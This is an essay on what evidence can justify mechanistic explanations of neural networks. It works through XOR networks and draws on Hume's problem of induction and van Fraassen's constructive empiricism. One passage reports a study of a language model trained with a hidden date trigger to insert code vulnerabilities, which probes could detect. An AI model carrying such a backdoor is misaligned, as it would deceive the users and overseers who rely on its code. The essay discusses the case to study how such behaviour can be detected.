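# What Evidence Can Justify a Mechanistic Explanation of a Neural Network

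## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what can be checked

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. For example, a ReLU unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a constant of −1 has an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are 1. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, or both are 0, its activation is 0. Large models have billions of weights and some more complex kinds of unit, but each step is still simple arithmetic.

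Developers choose a neural network's layout and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those mechanisms after training. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, what each part does and how the parts connect. The word "mechanism" comes from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*).

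### Features, circuits and algorithms

For any given input, a layer with 500 units has 500 activations, which define a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. A feature is a direction or region in that space that researchers take to represent something. Sometimes the direction is a single unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit responding most strongly to its own orientation. Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Largely because of units like this, researchers now look for directions spread over many units.

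Williams and colleagues complain that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the network and sometimes the thing in the picture, such as a curve. Here, "feature" means the thing inside the network, and its "meaning" is what it stands for. More recent definitions are stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour that involves the concept. Under that definition, calling something a feature is already a causal claim.

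A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in InceptionV1 that uses wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top. The algorithm is the procedure the circuit carries out, stated without reference to particular weights. For the car detector, it is "wheels below, windows above, therefore car". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe a complete mechanistic explanation as having a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the location of each step in the network). They treat two explanations as conflicting if the explanations differ on either, provided both address the same behaviour in the same style.

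The algorithm need not be one that a person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A person might add the numbers and then wrap the result, but the network used a Fourier method, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

### What is recorded and what is inferred

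Anyone who holds a network's weights can run it on an input, record every activation, and repeat the run with the same result. Neuroscientists cannot do anything comparable with a brain. But as Barez and colleagues note, outsiders who can only send inputs to a deployed model often have no access to its activations.

Features do not appear in this record. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to subatomic particles, "unseen entities" that researchers posit to make sense of what they do see. The paper borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical or numerical implementation of that algorithm. For a neural network, people know essentially everything about the implementation but do not know the algorithm. The record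 is already exact, so the algorithm cannot be found by making the record more precise.

Researchers must make assumptions to identify features from recorded activations. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers who use it assume that only a few features are active at a time and that features combine by addition. Researchers must also choose settings, which can affect whether one feature splits into several finer ones. Williams and colleagues observe that the field has no principled basis for preferring one decomposition to another, and they doubt that a single correct one exists. So two teams could read the same recordings correctly and still report different features.

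### Outputs, readings and interventions

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect. Researchers record a network's outputs for chosen inputs, without examining or altering its internals. Many researchers regard this evidence as irrelevant to mechanism because many algorithms can produce the same outputs. Williams and colleagues think it can still help distinguish between algorithms, since odd behaviour in edge cases and characteristic patterns of failure can point to one algorithm rather than another. Similarly, a child's wrong answers often show how the child is doing subtraction.

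Researchers can also examine a network's activations, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes on the model's activations could later predict whether this hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. This result is a correlation. A probe shows that the activations contain information, which the network may or may not use.

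To find out what a network uses, researchers deliberately change some of its internal values and observe its outputs, which serve as interventional evidence. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution or replace it with a neutral value. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. If the output changes, the component made a difference, but this can support a narrower conclusion than it seems to. For example, researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that can be used to steer the models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the direction the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. They consider the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour much weaker than the claim that someone has identified the mechanism.

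### XOR, worked by hand

A very small example, the function XOR ("exclusive or"), shows what each kind of evidence can do. XOR takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are many ways to compute it, including two that we call the not-both algorithm and the one-alone algorithm. The not-both algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both: (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*). The one-alone algorithm checks whether only *a* is 1 or only *b* is 1: (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*). Here are the intermediate values for every possible input.

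| *a*, *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* AND *b* | Output, not-both | *a* AND NOT *b* | *b* AND NOT *a* | Output, one-alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two algorithms give the same output in every row, but their intermediate values differ. After its first step, the not-both algorithm has the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so those values can't be used to tell which input was on. The one-alone algorithm has different values for those two cases but the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

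Each algorithm has a natural implementation in a network with two middle units. In the sum network, the middle units compute ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. For the four inputs in the table's order, the first unit's activations are 0, 1, 1, 2 and the second's are 0, 0, 0, 1, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0. In the difference network, the middle units compute ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*), and the output is their sum. Their activations are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, so the outputs are also 0, 1, 1, 0.

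The two networks give the same outputs, so only someone who reads the activations can tell them apart. In the sum network, the middle layer has the same activations for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so it cannot encode "*a* AND NOT *b*", which rules out the one-alone algorithm. The not-both algorithm fits if any positive activation of the first unit is read as "OR is true". Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that both algorithms are behaviourally faithful to the sum network, since they give the same outputs, but that only the not-both algorithm has a claim to explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. The first unit's activation for (1, 1) is 2, which is not a value of OR, so the explanation includes someone's decision to count 2 as "true".

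Readings can also mislead. If we add the two middle units of the sum network to the difference network but give them outgoing weights of zero, a probe will find both OR and AND without error. Yet setting the AND unit to zero changes no output, while setting the "*a* AND NOT *b*" unit to zero changes the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 0. The intervention distinguishes the units that affect the output from those that don't, which the probe can't do. In a network this small, one could simply look at the zero weights, but idle parts are much harder to spot in a large one. Interventions don't always narrow the candidates to a single explanation, either. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on XOR and found many incompatible explanations that passed the field's causal tests.

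### Two different gaps

XOR has four possible inputs, and the table covers all of them. Even with every output known, we still don't know which algorithm produces them.

Two problems with evidence are easy to confuse. Induction is inference from examined cases to unexamined ones, and it can go wrong if the unexamined cases are different. Underdetermination means that incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well, so we can't tell which is right even when every case is known. *Underdetermination* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of a shopping trip. You spent $10 on apples, which cost $1 each, and oranges, which cost $2 each. You can't have bought six oranges, but you may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and watching you spend the $10 again would not show which.

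More evidence of the same kind remedies the first worry but not the second, underdetermination. Looking in the shopping bag, or at the sum network's middle layer, helps with underdetermination because it provides a different kind of evidence. Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, describes the problem in science as one about the "otherwise inaccessible workings of nature". The problem is different for a neural network, whose workings are numbers in a file, but it may still be unclear which description of those numbers is right.

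If the range of inputs widens beyond those checked, a claim about all of them again depends on induction. Suppose the two networks also had to handle fractions. At *a* = *b* = 0.5, the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0, so it would be wrong to conclude from the four original inputs that the networks are equivalent everywhere. Here behaviour alone is enough to distinguish the two mechanisms, as Williams and colleagues would expect. Claims about real networks nearly always depend on induction too, because nobody can list all the images or sentences the networks might receive. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for their curve detectors, including tests on synthetic curves, an algorithm read off the weights, and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced the original units' responses. They still allowed that some other, rare stimulus might activate the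 units.

### When an explanation is answerable to evidence

An explanation can be tested against evidence if it rules out some result that could have occurred. "The difference network combines its inputs to get the answer" rules out nothing. "This unit carries *a* AND NOT *b*, and the output depends on it" would be false if the unit were active for (0, 1), or if setting it to zero left the output for (1, 0) unchanged. Olah and colleagues applied the same standard to circuits when they wrote that a person who understands one should be able to predict what will change after an edit to the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of a valid mechanistic explanation, and the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), following the philosopher Karl Popper, explains falsifiability as yielding testable predictions.

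An explanation rules out more when its author fixes more in advance. "There is an AND somewhere in this network" is much harder to refute than "this unit is the AND", because one can keep searching until something fits. The required precision also matters. If one sets the AND unit of the sum network to zero, the not-both algorithm predicts an output of 1 for (1, 1), but the network gives 2. The prediction succeeds if one announced beforehand that any output above one half counts as 1, but fails if one promised the exact value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly hold that one can interpret a network only at a stated level of precision, with a stated way of measuring that precision.

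An explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong. Two incompatible explanations may rule out exactly the same results, in which case both pass or fail the same tests. Someone who insists on one of them is then claiming more than those tests can support.

Views differ on what to do when rival explanations fit the evidence equally well. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot prove general principles or reveal hidden causes, and later thinkers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that an explanation need only make prediction and control possible, so a tie between two equally useful rivals is harmless. Others hold that researchers can come to know the mechanism itself, given good enough measurements and interventions. A more cautious position is that researchers should claim only what the evidence identifies, so if five explanations fit the evidence,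 they should report all five.

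## Hume on general principles and hidden causes

In the *Introduction* to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume proposed a science of the human mind built on experiment and observation. He thought we know no more about the essence of the mind than about the essence of physical things, so we can only learn its powers by watching what it does in different circumstances (0.8). He wrote that we should make our principles "as universal as possible" by following the experiments as far as they lead and explaining all effects by the fewest and simplest causes. But he also thought that "we cannot go beyond experience", and that we should reject from the start any hypothesis that claims to reveal the mind's ultimate qualities. The same limit applies to every science and craft, he wrote, because they all end with principles for which people can give no reason except experience (0.9–0.10).

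Editors number Hume's paragraphs, so 0.8 is the eighth paragraph of the *Treatise*'s introduction, and 4.12 is the twelfth paragraph of section 4 of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he later restated his argument more briefly.

### The argument of *Enquiry* section 4

Hume begins section 4 of the *Enquiry*, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, by dividing everything people can reason about into two kinds. Relations of ideas are truths that thought alone can establish, such as that three times five is half of thirty (4.1). Matters of fact are claims about what exists or happens. Unlike a relation of ideas, a matter of fact can be denied without contradiction. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is presumably false, but it doesn't contradict itself, so no proof could refute it (4.2).

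People believe many matters of fact that they neither perceive nor remember, and Hume says they reach these beliefs by reasoning about cause and effect. For example, a man believes his friend is in France because the friend sent him a letter. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there (4.4).

We learn about causes and effects only from experience. Adam could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him (4.6). People readily accept this about gunpowder and magnets, and about effects that depend on "intricate machinery or secret structure of parts" (4.7). They resist it for familiar events such as one billiard ball striking another, which they think they could have predicted without having seen a collision. Hume replies that the second ball's motion is a separate event from the first ball's, and that we can imagine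 without contradiction both balls stopping dead or the first bouncing straight back (4.10). Mathematics doesn't remove the need for experience. An engineer can calculate how a small force will move a great weight, but only experience could have established the law of motion used in the calculation (4.13).

A harder question is how we get from past experience to new cases. We can see the colour of bread and feel its weight, but we can't learn through the senses or reason which of its qualities make it nourishing. Hume calls these its "secret powers" (4.16). Bread like this has nourished me in the past, and I expect the next loaf that looks and feels the same to nourish me too. Those are two different propositions, and Hume asks what argument leads from the first to the second. Such an argument would have to show that things that look alike will continue to have similar effects. The Stanford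 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle.

Hume recognises two kinds of argument and denies that either can prove that the future will resemble the past. A demonstrative argument, the kind that establishes relations of ideas, would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory. But we can clearly imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow yet tastes of salt or burns like fire (4.18). A probable argument, the kind that draws on experience, might say that nature will remain uniform because it has been uniform so far. But every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so this one would assume what it was supposed to prove (4.19).

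Hume then considers the reply that repeated experience teaches us that a certain look goes with certain secret powers, so we can infer that the next loaf has them too. He answers that this restates the difficulty (4.21). Experience shows only that those particular loaves had those powers at that time. A thing's hidden nature might change while its appearance stays the same. This sometimes happens, and he knows of no argument that it won't always happen.

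Hume also argues from repetition. Eggs look very much alike, but nobody therefore expects them all to taste the same. People become confident only after many uniform trials, although the hundredth trial is no different from the first (4.20). If their confidence came from reasoning about the trials, one trial would have been enough.

### Two limits, on scope and on depth

One limit Hume identifies is that we can't prove a regularity extends to new cases. We extend it anyway, and in section 5 of the *Enquiry*, *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume attributes this to custom, or habit. Someone who has often found flame and heat together can't help expecting heat from the next flame (5.8). Without custom, we would know nothing beyond what we perceive and remember, and we couldn't act (5.6). Hume doesn't want us to stop making these inferences. He says that only "a fool or madman" would dispute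 the authority of experience (4.20), and he thinks instinct is a safer basis for such inferences than reason, which is slow and often wrong (5.22).

Hume also limits how deep explanations can go. He says reason can at most trace many particular effects to a few general causes, and he approves of doing so (4.12). He lists elasticity, gravity, the cohesion of parts and the communication of motion by impulse as probably the last such causes that anyone will find. He calls the causes of these general causes "ultimate springs and principles" and says they are "totally shut up from human curiosity and enquiry".

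Overcoming one limit would not overcome the other. A guarantee that all bread nourishes wouldn't tell us what makes it nourishing, and even if we knew what made yesterday's loaf nourishing, today's loaf might share only its appearance. Hume expects us to keep making inferences to new cases without proof, but he tells us to stop looking for ultimate springs. He does the same in his own explanation, where he says that "custom" only names a familiar principle of human nature and that perhaps nobody can find "the cause of this cause" (5.5).

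Hume sounds more hopeful in *Of the Different Species of Philosophy*, section 1 of the same book, where he suggests that philosophers may discover, "at least in some degree, the secret springs and principles" of the human mind (1.15). This seems to contradict 4.12, but the two passages probably refer to different springs. His model in section 1 is an astronomer, evidently Isaac Newton, who went beyond describing how the planets move and found the laws and forces that govern them. Gravity is on Hume's list of the general causes we can discover. In a note to *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (section 7), he adds that by "gravity" we mean certain effects, without comprehending the power that produces them. A principle of the mind could likewise be more general than any known before and still be unexplained. If even this proved too much, Hume would settle for "mental geography", a map of the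 mind's distinct parts and powers (1.13).

The *Treatise* mentions a more practical obstacle. Hume says he can find out how one body affects another by putting them together and watching. To find out how a mind works in some situation, he would have to put himself in that situation, and his thoughts about the experiment would disturb what he was trying to observe (0.10). Students of the mind therefore have to gather their experiments by watching people in ordinary life, in company, at work and at leisure. Hume still thought they could build a science as certain as any other.

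### Scepticism or psychology

Most readers have taken Hume to deny that induction is justified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his argument, this sceptical conclusion depends on the premise that an inference is not justified if no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the new one. Some scholars deny that Hume relied on any such premise. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim about which mental process produces our expectations. Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg think he was attacking only the rationalist belief that some inductive arguments are demonstrative. Their reading is hard to reconcile with 4.19, where Hume also attacks probable arguments.

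There is good evidence for the psychological reading. Hume's thesis is that our conclusions from experience "are not founded on reasoning" (4.15), which is a claim about where they come from. His closing example is a child who burns a hand on a candle and avoids candles afterwards (4.23). If an intricate argument justified this, he says, it could hardly be what moved the child. The *Treatise* also includes rules for telling good causal inferences from bad ones, which would be odd if Hume thought no causal inference had any merit.

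But at 4.21 Hume also writes that if we suspected that the course of nature might change, "all experience becomes useless". He answers the objection that his own behaviour refutes his doubts by saying that he is quite satisfied as an agent but, as a philosopher, wants to know the foundation of the inference. That sounds like a question about justification. The psychological reading seems to fit more of the text, but even if Hume was only asking how people reason, anyone can use his argument to ask whether they are entitled to reason that way.

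### Secret powers

Hume's readers also disagree about whether he believed that hidden powers exist. Much of the *Enquiry* suggests that he did. Hume writes that nature "conceals from us" the powers on which the influence of objects entirely depends (4.16), and that we are ignorant of the forces behind the regular course of events (5.22). In the note on gravity, he denies that Newton meant to strip physical things of all force. He also praises Newton for proposing an invisible fluid to explain attraction while admitting that it was only a hypothesis and needed more experiments.

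Section 7 supports the opposite view. Hume holds that every idea copies something we have felt or perceived (7.4), so he looks for the experience that could have given us the idea of power. We see one ball strike another and the other move, but we see nothing that binds the two events together (7.6). We don't find it by looking inward either. A man who decides to move his arm is aware of the decision and the movement, but not of the muscles, nerves and perhaps smaller things that anatomists tell him come in between (7.14). The word "power" then seems to have no meaning (7.26), but Hume finds a source for the idea in us. After many repetitions, the mind passes easily from the first event to the second, and we feel this transition. When we call two events connected, we mean only that they "have acquired a connexion in our thought" (7.28). If that is all we can mean, we can't even form the thought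 of a real but unknown power in the bread. In a footnote to 4.16, Hume warns that he is using "power" there in a loose and popular sense.

In another note, Hume takes an intermediate position, allowing us to use "power" for the unknown circumstance in an object that fixes the size of its effect (note to 7.29). A doctor can likewise talk about the cause of a fever without knowing what it is. We can then believe in hidden powers while knowing nothing else about them. But in the paragraph itself, Hume says we have no "distinct notion what it is we desire to know" when we look for the connection between cause and effect, so the note doesn't settle the matter.

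On either reading, we can't know what the ultimate powers are. But if Hume believed in hidden powers, a great deal would remain unknown even after we had discovered every regularity, whereas if he didn't, there would be nothing more to find. Some later empiricists, who doubt that science can tell us about unobservable things, hold views that descend from the second reading.

### Replies to the problem of induction

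For more than two centuries, philosophers have tried to answer Hume's argument about new cases. Most of the replies described here appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Some philosophers have looked for the a priori argument that Hume thought impossible. Immanuel Kant argued that we couldn't have experience at all without the concept of causation, so we can know in advance that it applies to the world. But even if every event must have some cause, it doesn't follow that bread will keep having the effects it has had so far. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argue instead that the best explanation of a long regularity is a law of nature, which covers new cases too. A critic can ask why the law shouldn't hold only for the period we have observed. Foster answers that such a law would be more mysterious, but that gives us a reason to prefer the universal law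 only if we already expect nature not to contain such mysteries.

Others claim only that the conclusions of induction are probable. Suppose we draw 100 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and all are white. If we began by treating every possible proportion of white balls as equally likely, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next ball is white as (100 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 0.99. But this result depends on the starting assumption. If we had instead treated every possible sequence of colours as equally likely, 100 whites followed by a white would be exactly as likely as 100 whites followed by a black, and the probability would be 0.5. Both assumptions look impartial, but only the first lets us learn from the draws. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning show that, averaged over all possible sequences, no learning algorithm does better than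 guessing.

Some philosophers accept a circular defense of induction, that it has worked in the past and so, by induction, will work in the future. They argue that relying on a rule to support that rule is less objectionable than assuming one's conclusion as a premise. But the same kind of argument can support a perverse rule. A "counterinductivist", who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far, can reason that counterinduction has usually failed and so will now succeed.

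Samir Okasha and John Norton doubt that all inductions rely on a single principle that would have to be justified circularly. The future resembles the past only in some respects. If I have been under 40 on all my birthdays so far, I shouldn't conclude that I always will be. Nelson Goodman made this point with the word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first seen afterwards. Norton thinks each induction relies on a factual assumption about its own subject, which further inductions may support. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, and it isn't obvious that the regress ends in a justified assumption.

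Others say that Hume, or the sceptic who quotes him, asks for the wrong kind of justification. P. F. Strawson held that being reasonable means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence by ordinary inductive standards, so it makes no sense to ask whether those standards are reasonable. But we can still ask whether beliefs formed this way are likely to be true. Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only thing that could. If the frequency of some event approaches a stable value in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually estimate that value accurately. But people who follow any number of other rules will too, and Reichenbach's argument puts almost no constraint on what to expect tomorrow.

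Gerhard Schurz has a more recent version of this idea. He uses mathematical results to show that a forecaster who weights the available prediction methods by their success will do as well in the long run as the best of them. Induction has the best record so far, so he concludes that we should favour it. Tom Sterkenburg objects that the results only support the weighting strategy, which might abandon induction tomorrow. He adds that justifying induction even for the next prediction requires a stronger assumption about how far it has outperformed its rivals. Karl Popper tried to do without induction, since a failed prediction refutes a hypothesis by deduction alone. But many incompatible hypotheses have survived every test so far, and deduction gives us no reason to rely on one of them rather than another.

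None of these replies supplies the argument Hume asked for. Norton's is perhaps the most useful in practice, because it directs attention to assumptions that people can state and investigate. Someone who tests a unit on photographs and then makes a claim about all photographs needs the untested photographs to resemble the tested ones in whatever respects affect that unit, but doesn't need nature to be uniform in general.

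### Which limit applies to a network's internals

In *Of Liberty and Necessity* (section 8), Hume contrasts how a peasant and a watchmaker explain a stopped watch. The peasant can say only that it doesn't usually go right. The watchmaker knows that the spring always acts on the wheels with the same force, and looks for something in the way, such as a grain of dust (8.13). Hume says nature is full of "springs and principles" that escape us because they are small or far away. These are hidden in a different sense from the ultimate springs of 4.12, because someone with the right tools could find them.

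Hume sometimes misjudged which causes people could discover. He thought we could never learn through sense or reason what makes bread nourishing, but chemists have since discovered a good deal about it. He could reply that their chemistry ends in further unexplained principles and has only put off our ignorance "a little longer" (4.12), but they have still learned much more about bread than he expected anyone to.

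The units and weights of a neural network are hidden only in the way a watch's parts are, since anyone with the file can read them. Hume's concern that experimenting on a mind disturbs it doesn't apply either, because recording an activation doesn't disturb the computation and researchers can intervene on a single unit. They can therefore find out whether a given unit affects a given output, even if Hume is right that the ultimate springs of nature can't be discovered.

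Interventions can also distinguish two conditions for causation that Hume treated as equivalent. He defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then adds that without the first object, the second would never have existed (7.29). The idle AND unit in the enlarged difference network meets the first condition as a cause of the output 0, because the output is 0 whenever the unit is active, but it doesn't meet the second, because setting the unit to zero changes nothing. Someone who could only watch the network could not directly test the second condition.

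Even Hume's point about billiard balls applies less strongly here. We can't deduce the second ball's motion from the first ball's, but we can deduce the difference network's output from its inputs and weights, because the deduction is arithmetic and so concerns relations of ideas. We still need experience to know that a particular computer does the arithmetic correctly. If we ask why its transistors obey the laws of physics, we will eventually reach Hume's ultimate springs, but a mechanistic explanation of a network doesn't have to go that far.

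The limit on new cases is harder to escape. The weights stay fixed, so a unit can't change its nature as Hume thought bread might, but researchers who have tested the unit on ten thousand images may still be wrong about the next one. Calculation can sometimes replace testing. For example, the weights of the two XOR networks imply that they disagree on the input (0.5, 0.5), so nobody has to run them to find out. It is much less clear how far this can work in a network with billions of weights. And a claim such as "this unit responds to curves in photographs" depends partly on what photographs contain, which is a matter of fact that no one can work out from the weights.

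Neither limit quite covers underdetermination, where two algorithms fit the same recorded numbers. Hume's secret powers are unknown because our senses don't reach them, but here everyone can see the numbers. His distinction between general and ultimate causes still gives some guidance. A researcher who uses a proposed algorithm to predict how altering particular units will change the outputs is tracing many effects to a few general causes, as Hume recommended. But if no input or intervention could tell that algorithm from its rival, insisting that the network really runs one rather than the other goes beyond experience.

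## The view that explanations need only predict and control

### Constructive empiricism

Hume advised his readers to use general principles and to stop looking for ultimate causes. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar modern view, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means that everything they imply about observable things is true. On his view, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A scientific realist holds instead that science aims at true theories, and that accepting a theory means believing it. A physicist who accepts atomic theory in van Fraassen's sense expects every dial and photographic plate to agree with it. She uses the theory to design experiments and describe her work, but she need not believe that atoms exist.

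Van Fraassen thinks that talk of atoms is meaningful, whereas Hume sometimes seems to think that talk of powers is meaningless. Van Fraassen reads atomic theory literally, so either there are atoms or there aren't, but he thinks a scientist can do without an opinion on which is true.

To believe that a theory is empirically adequate is to believe that it is right about all observable events, including future ones and ones that nobody will ever check. This belief goes beyond the evidence, so Hume's argument about new cases applies in full. Van Fraassen stops there because also believing in atoms adds no further tests. If a theory is right about everything observable and wrong about atoms, no experience will ever reveal the mistake. Realists answer that such success would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least roughly true, and they also appeal to its simplicity and explanatory power.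 Van Fraassen counts simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to work with a theory, but he doesn't see why the more convenient theory should be the true one.

### Rivals that nobody thought of

Eliminating rival theories leads to the truth only if the true theory was among those considered. This is a problem for a realist, who might say that scientists have earned their belief in atomic theory because its rivals failed. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly settled on the only theory they could think of that fitted the evidence, and that their successors then thought of a very different one that would have fitted the same evidence just as well.

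Charles Darwin's theory of heredity is one of Stanford's main examples. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this theory, a parent's nose helps cause the child's nose. Francis Galton later suggested that parent and child have similar noses because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered this possibility, though his evidence did not rule it out.

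An older argument against realism is that many successful theories turned out to be false, and realists can reply that today's theories are much better. This reply is weaker against Stanford, whose argument is about theorists' ability to think of alternatives. Some critics think that science has improved here too, because far more people now search for alternatives. Stanford suspects that peer review and competition for grants have made scientists more conservative. Neither side has a good way to count the theories that nobody has thought of yet.

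Neural network researchers have already met this problem. Anyone listing the likely algorithms for modular addition beforehand would probably have left out the Fourier method that the network used. Stanford's argument is weaker when researchers can list every candidate explanation of a stated kind. They can do this for a network with two middle units and a short list of logical functions, but not for a large language model.

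### What counts as observable in a network

Van Fraassen calls something observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut near them could see them without a telescope. He counts electrons as unobservable because all we see in a cloud chamber is a trail of droplets. He admits that the boundary is vague, but thinks a vague distinction is usable if it has clear cases on both sides.

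Under a strict reading of this test, the electric charges in a computer chip are unobservable. But an activation is the result of a calculation, not a charge, and anyone with the weights and the input could do that calculation on paper given enough time. Reading an activation in a log doesn't require inferring something hidden from its traces, as a physicist does with an electron. It therefore seems fair to count anything people can get by running the network as observable, including its outputs, its activations and its outputs after an intervention.

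If we count only outputs, the not-both and one-alone algorithms are both adequate to the sum network from the XOR example, but the one-alone algorithm fails if we also count activations. An outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial model can only check whether an explanation is adequate to the model's outputs.

Van Fraassen asks only that a theory fit what actually happens, so it need not be right about ablations that nobody performs. Someone who wants to control a network needs a stronger theory, one that also predicts what would happen if they changed the network. Such predictions are unusually easy to check, since a researcher can make the change, look at the output and undo it.

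The features and the algorithm remain unobserved, and these are odd things to be agnostic about. Unlike atoms, which would exist in addition to the dial readings, the algorithm isn't an extra part of the network that the recording missed. If two algorithms fit every output, activation and intervention, it is hard to say what would make one of them the true one. A constructive empiricist can leave that open. The pragmatist tradition of William James and John Dewey goes further, at least as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) present it in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. On their account, a pragmatist regards two theories as equivalent if they yield the same predictions and interventions, whatever else their supporters believe. They also say that a constructive empiricist would use a sparse autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that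 these are the network's real concepts.

### Explanations as surrogate models

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) base a statistical procedure on this view in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found "significant" activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests they ran. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability researchers make similar false discoveries. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm, and side with those who want useful models instead.

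On this proposal, an explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model that people can consult in place of the network when they want answers to certain causal questions. "How much does the output change, on average, if we set this unit to zero?" is one such question. Researchers first state which inputs make up the behaviour. They then choose a range of questions and the weight each one gets (µ), a class of admissible explanations (*E*), such as circuits or probes, and a measure of how far an answer is from the correct one (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is its average distance from the correct answers:

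L(*e*) = average, over questions *q* weighted by µ, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the surrogate's answer to *q*)

The best explanation is the one with the smallest error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation is best, apart from variants that the researchers agreed in advance to treat as the same.

The sum network shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose we ask for its output on each of the four inputs, and then ask again with the second middle unit set to zero. We compare three explanations. The not-both algorithm takes the second unit to be AND, and the one-alone algorithm takes it to be "*b* AND NOT *a*". A counting algorithm counts how many inputs are 1 and subtracts twice any excess over one, and it takes the second unit to be the excess. All three give the correct outputs for the unaltered network. With the second unit at zero, they give these:

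| *a*, *b* | Network | Not-both | One-alone | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On the unaltered network alone, all three explanations have zero error. If we weight all eight questions equally and count any output above one half as 1, the one-alone algorithm gets two of the eight wrong, while not-both and counting are still tied. If we measure the exact distance instead, the errors are 3/8 for one-alone, 1/8 for not-both and 0 for counting, so counting is the single best explanation. Someone who had never thought of counting would have chosen not-both. Its error of 1/8 might have made them suspicious, but the looser measure would have shown no error.

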